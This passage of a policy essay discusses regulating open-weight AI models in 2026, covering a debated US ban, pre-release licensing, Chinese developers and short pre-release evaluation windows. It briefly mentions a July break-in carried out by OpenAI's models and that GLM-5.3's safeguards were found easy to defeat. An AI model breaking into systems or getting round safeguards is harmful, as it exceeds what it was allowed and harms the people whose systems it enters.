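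In August the Trump administration seemed to be looking for ways to regulate open models, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) says that by September Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, welcomed the decision.

A ban would mostly have affected people who obey the law. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in by OpenAI's models because safeguards on American frontier models blocked its requests for help. A ban would have stopped Hugging Face from using GLM-5.2, but a criminal who had already downloaded a copy would have kept using it.

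American developers' weights are easier to control, because an authority could require permission before they are first published. The free-speech problems of requiring permission would remain, and the benefit would often be small. If the government had refused to let Amazon publish Ergo on 1 December, anyone who wanted an open model could have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was about three months closer to the frontier. A refusal makes most sense for a model well ahead of every open rival, but companies are least inclined to release such models openly.

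### Developers who decline to join

Broad participation has a similar weakness, since a developer that refuses to join gives outsiders no access to its models before release. If it never publishes the weights, they can test only what customers see. They cannot test a model that the developer uses only for its own research, and a foreign licensing authority could not see that model either.

Joining international safety commitments does not guarantee much. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, and two years later, as Z.ai, it published GLM-5.3 with safeguards that Anthropic found easy to defeat. But it spent two weeks evaluating the model with vetted security partners before publishing the weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, said in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*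 (2026) that they knew of no Chinese laboratory that had previously justified such a delay publicly on safety grounds. International norms may have influenced the decision, as may the publicity around Mythos or the worry that a disaster would lead to a ban.

Only Beijing can compel Chinese developers to submit a model before release. It already requires them to file their public chatbots with the government, and it could add hacking and biology to the tests. It would also have to cover model weights published for users abroad, which it might not want to do because open models have won Chinese companies users worldwide.

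A smaller agreement would require less of China than a treaty on licences. Developers could promise to give a few institutes, including a Chinese one, the final model some weeks before publishing its weights. Z.ai's two-week delay and the 11 days Moonshot planned between launching Kimi K3 and publishing its weights suggest that companies can tolerate a short wait. The institutes produced their preliminary report on Kimi K3 in seven days, but CAISI needed 22 for its full assessment of GLM-5.2, so developers would have to wait about a week longer than Z.ai did.
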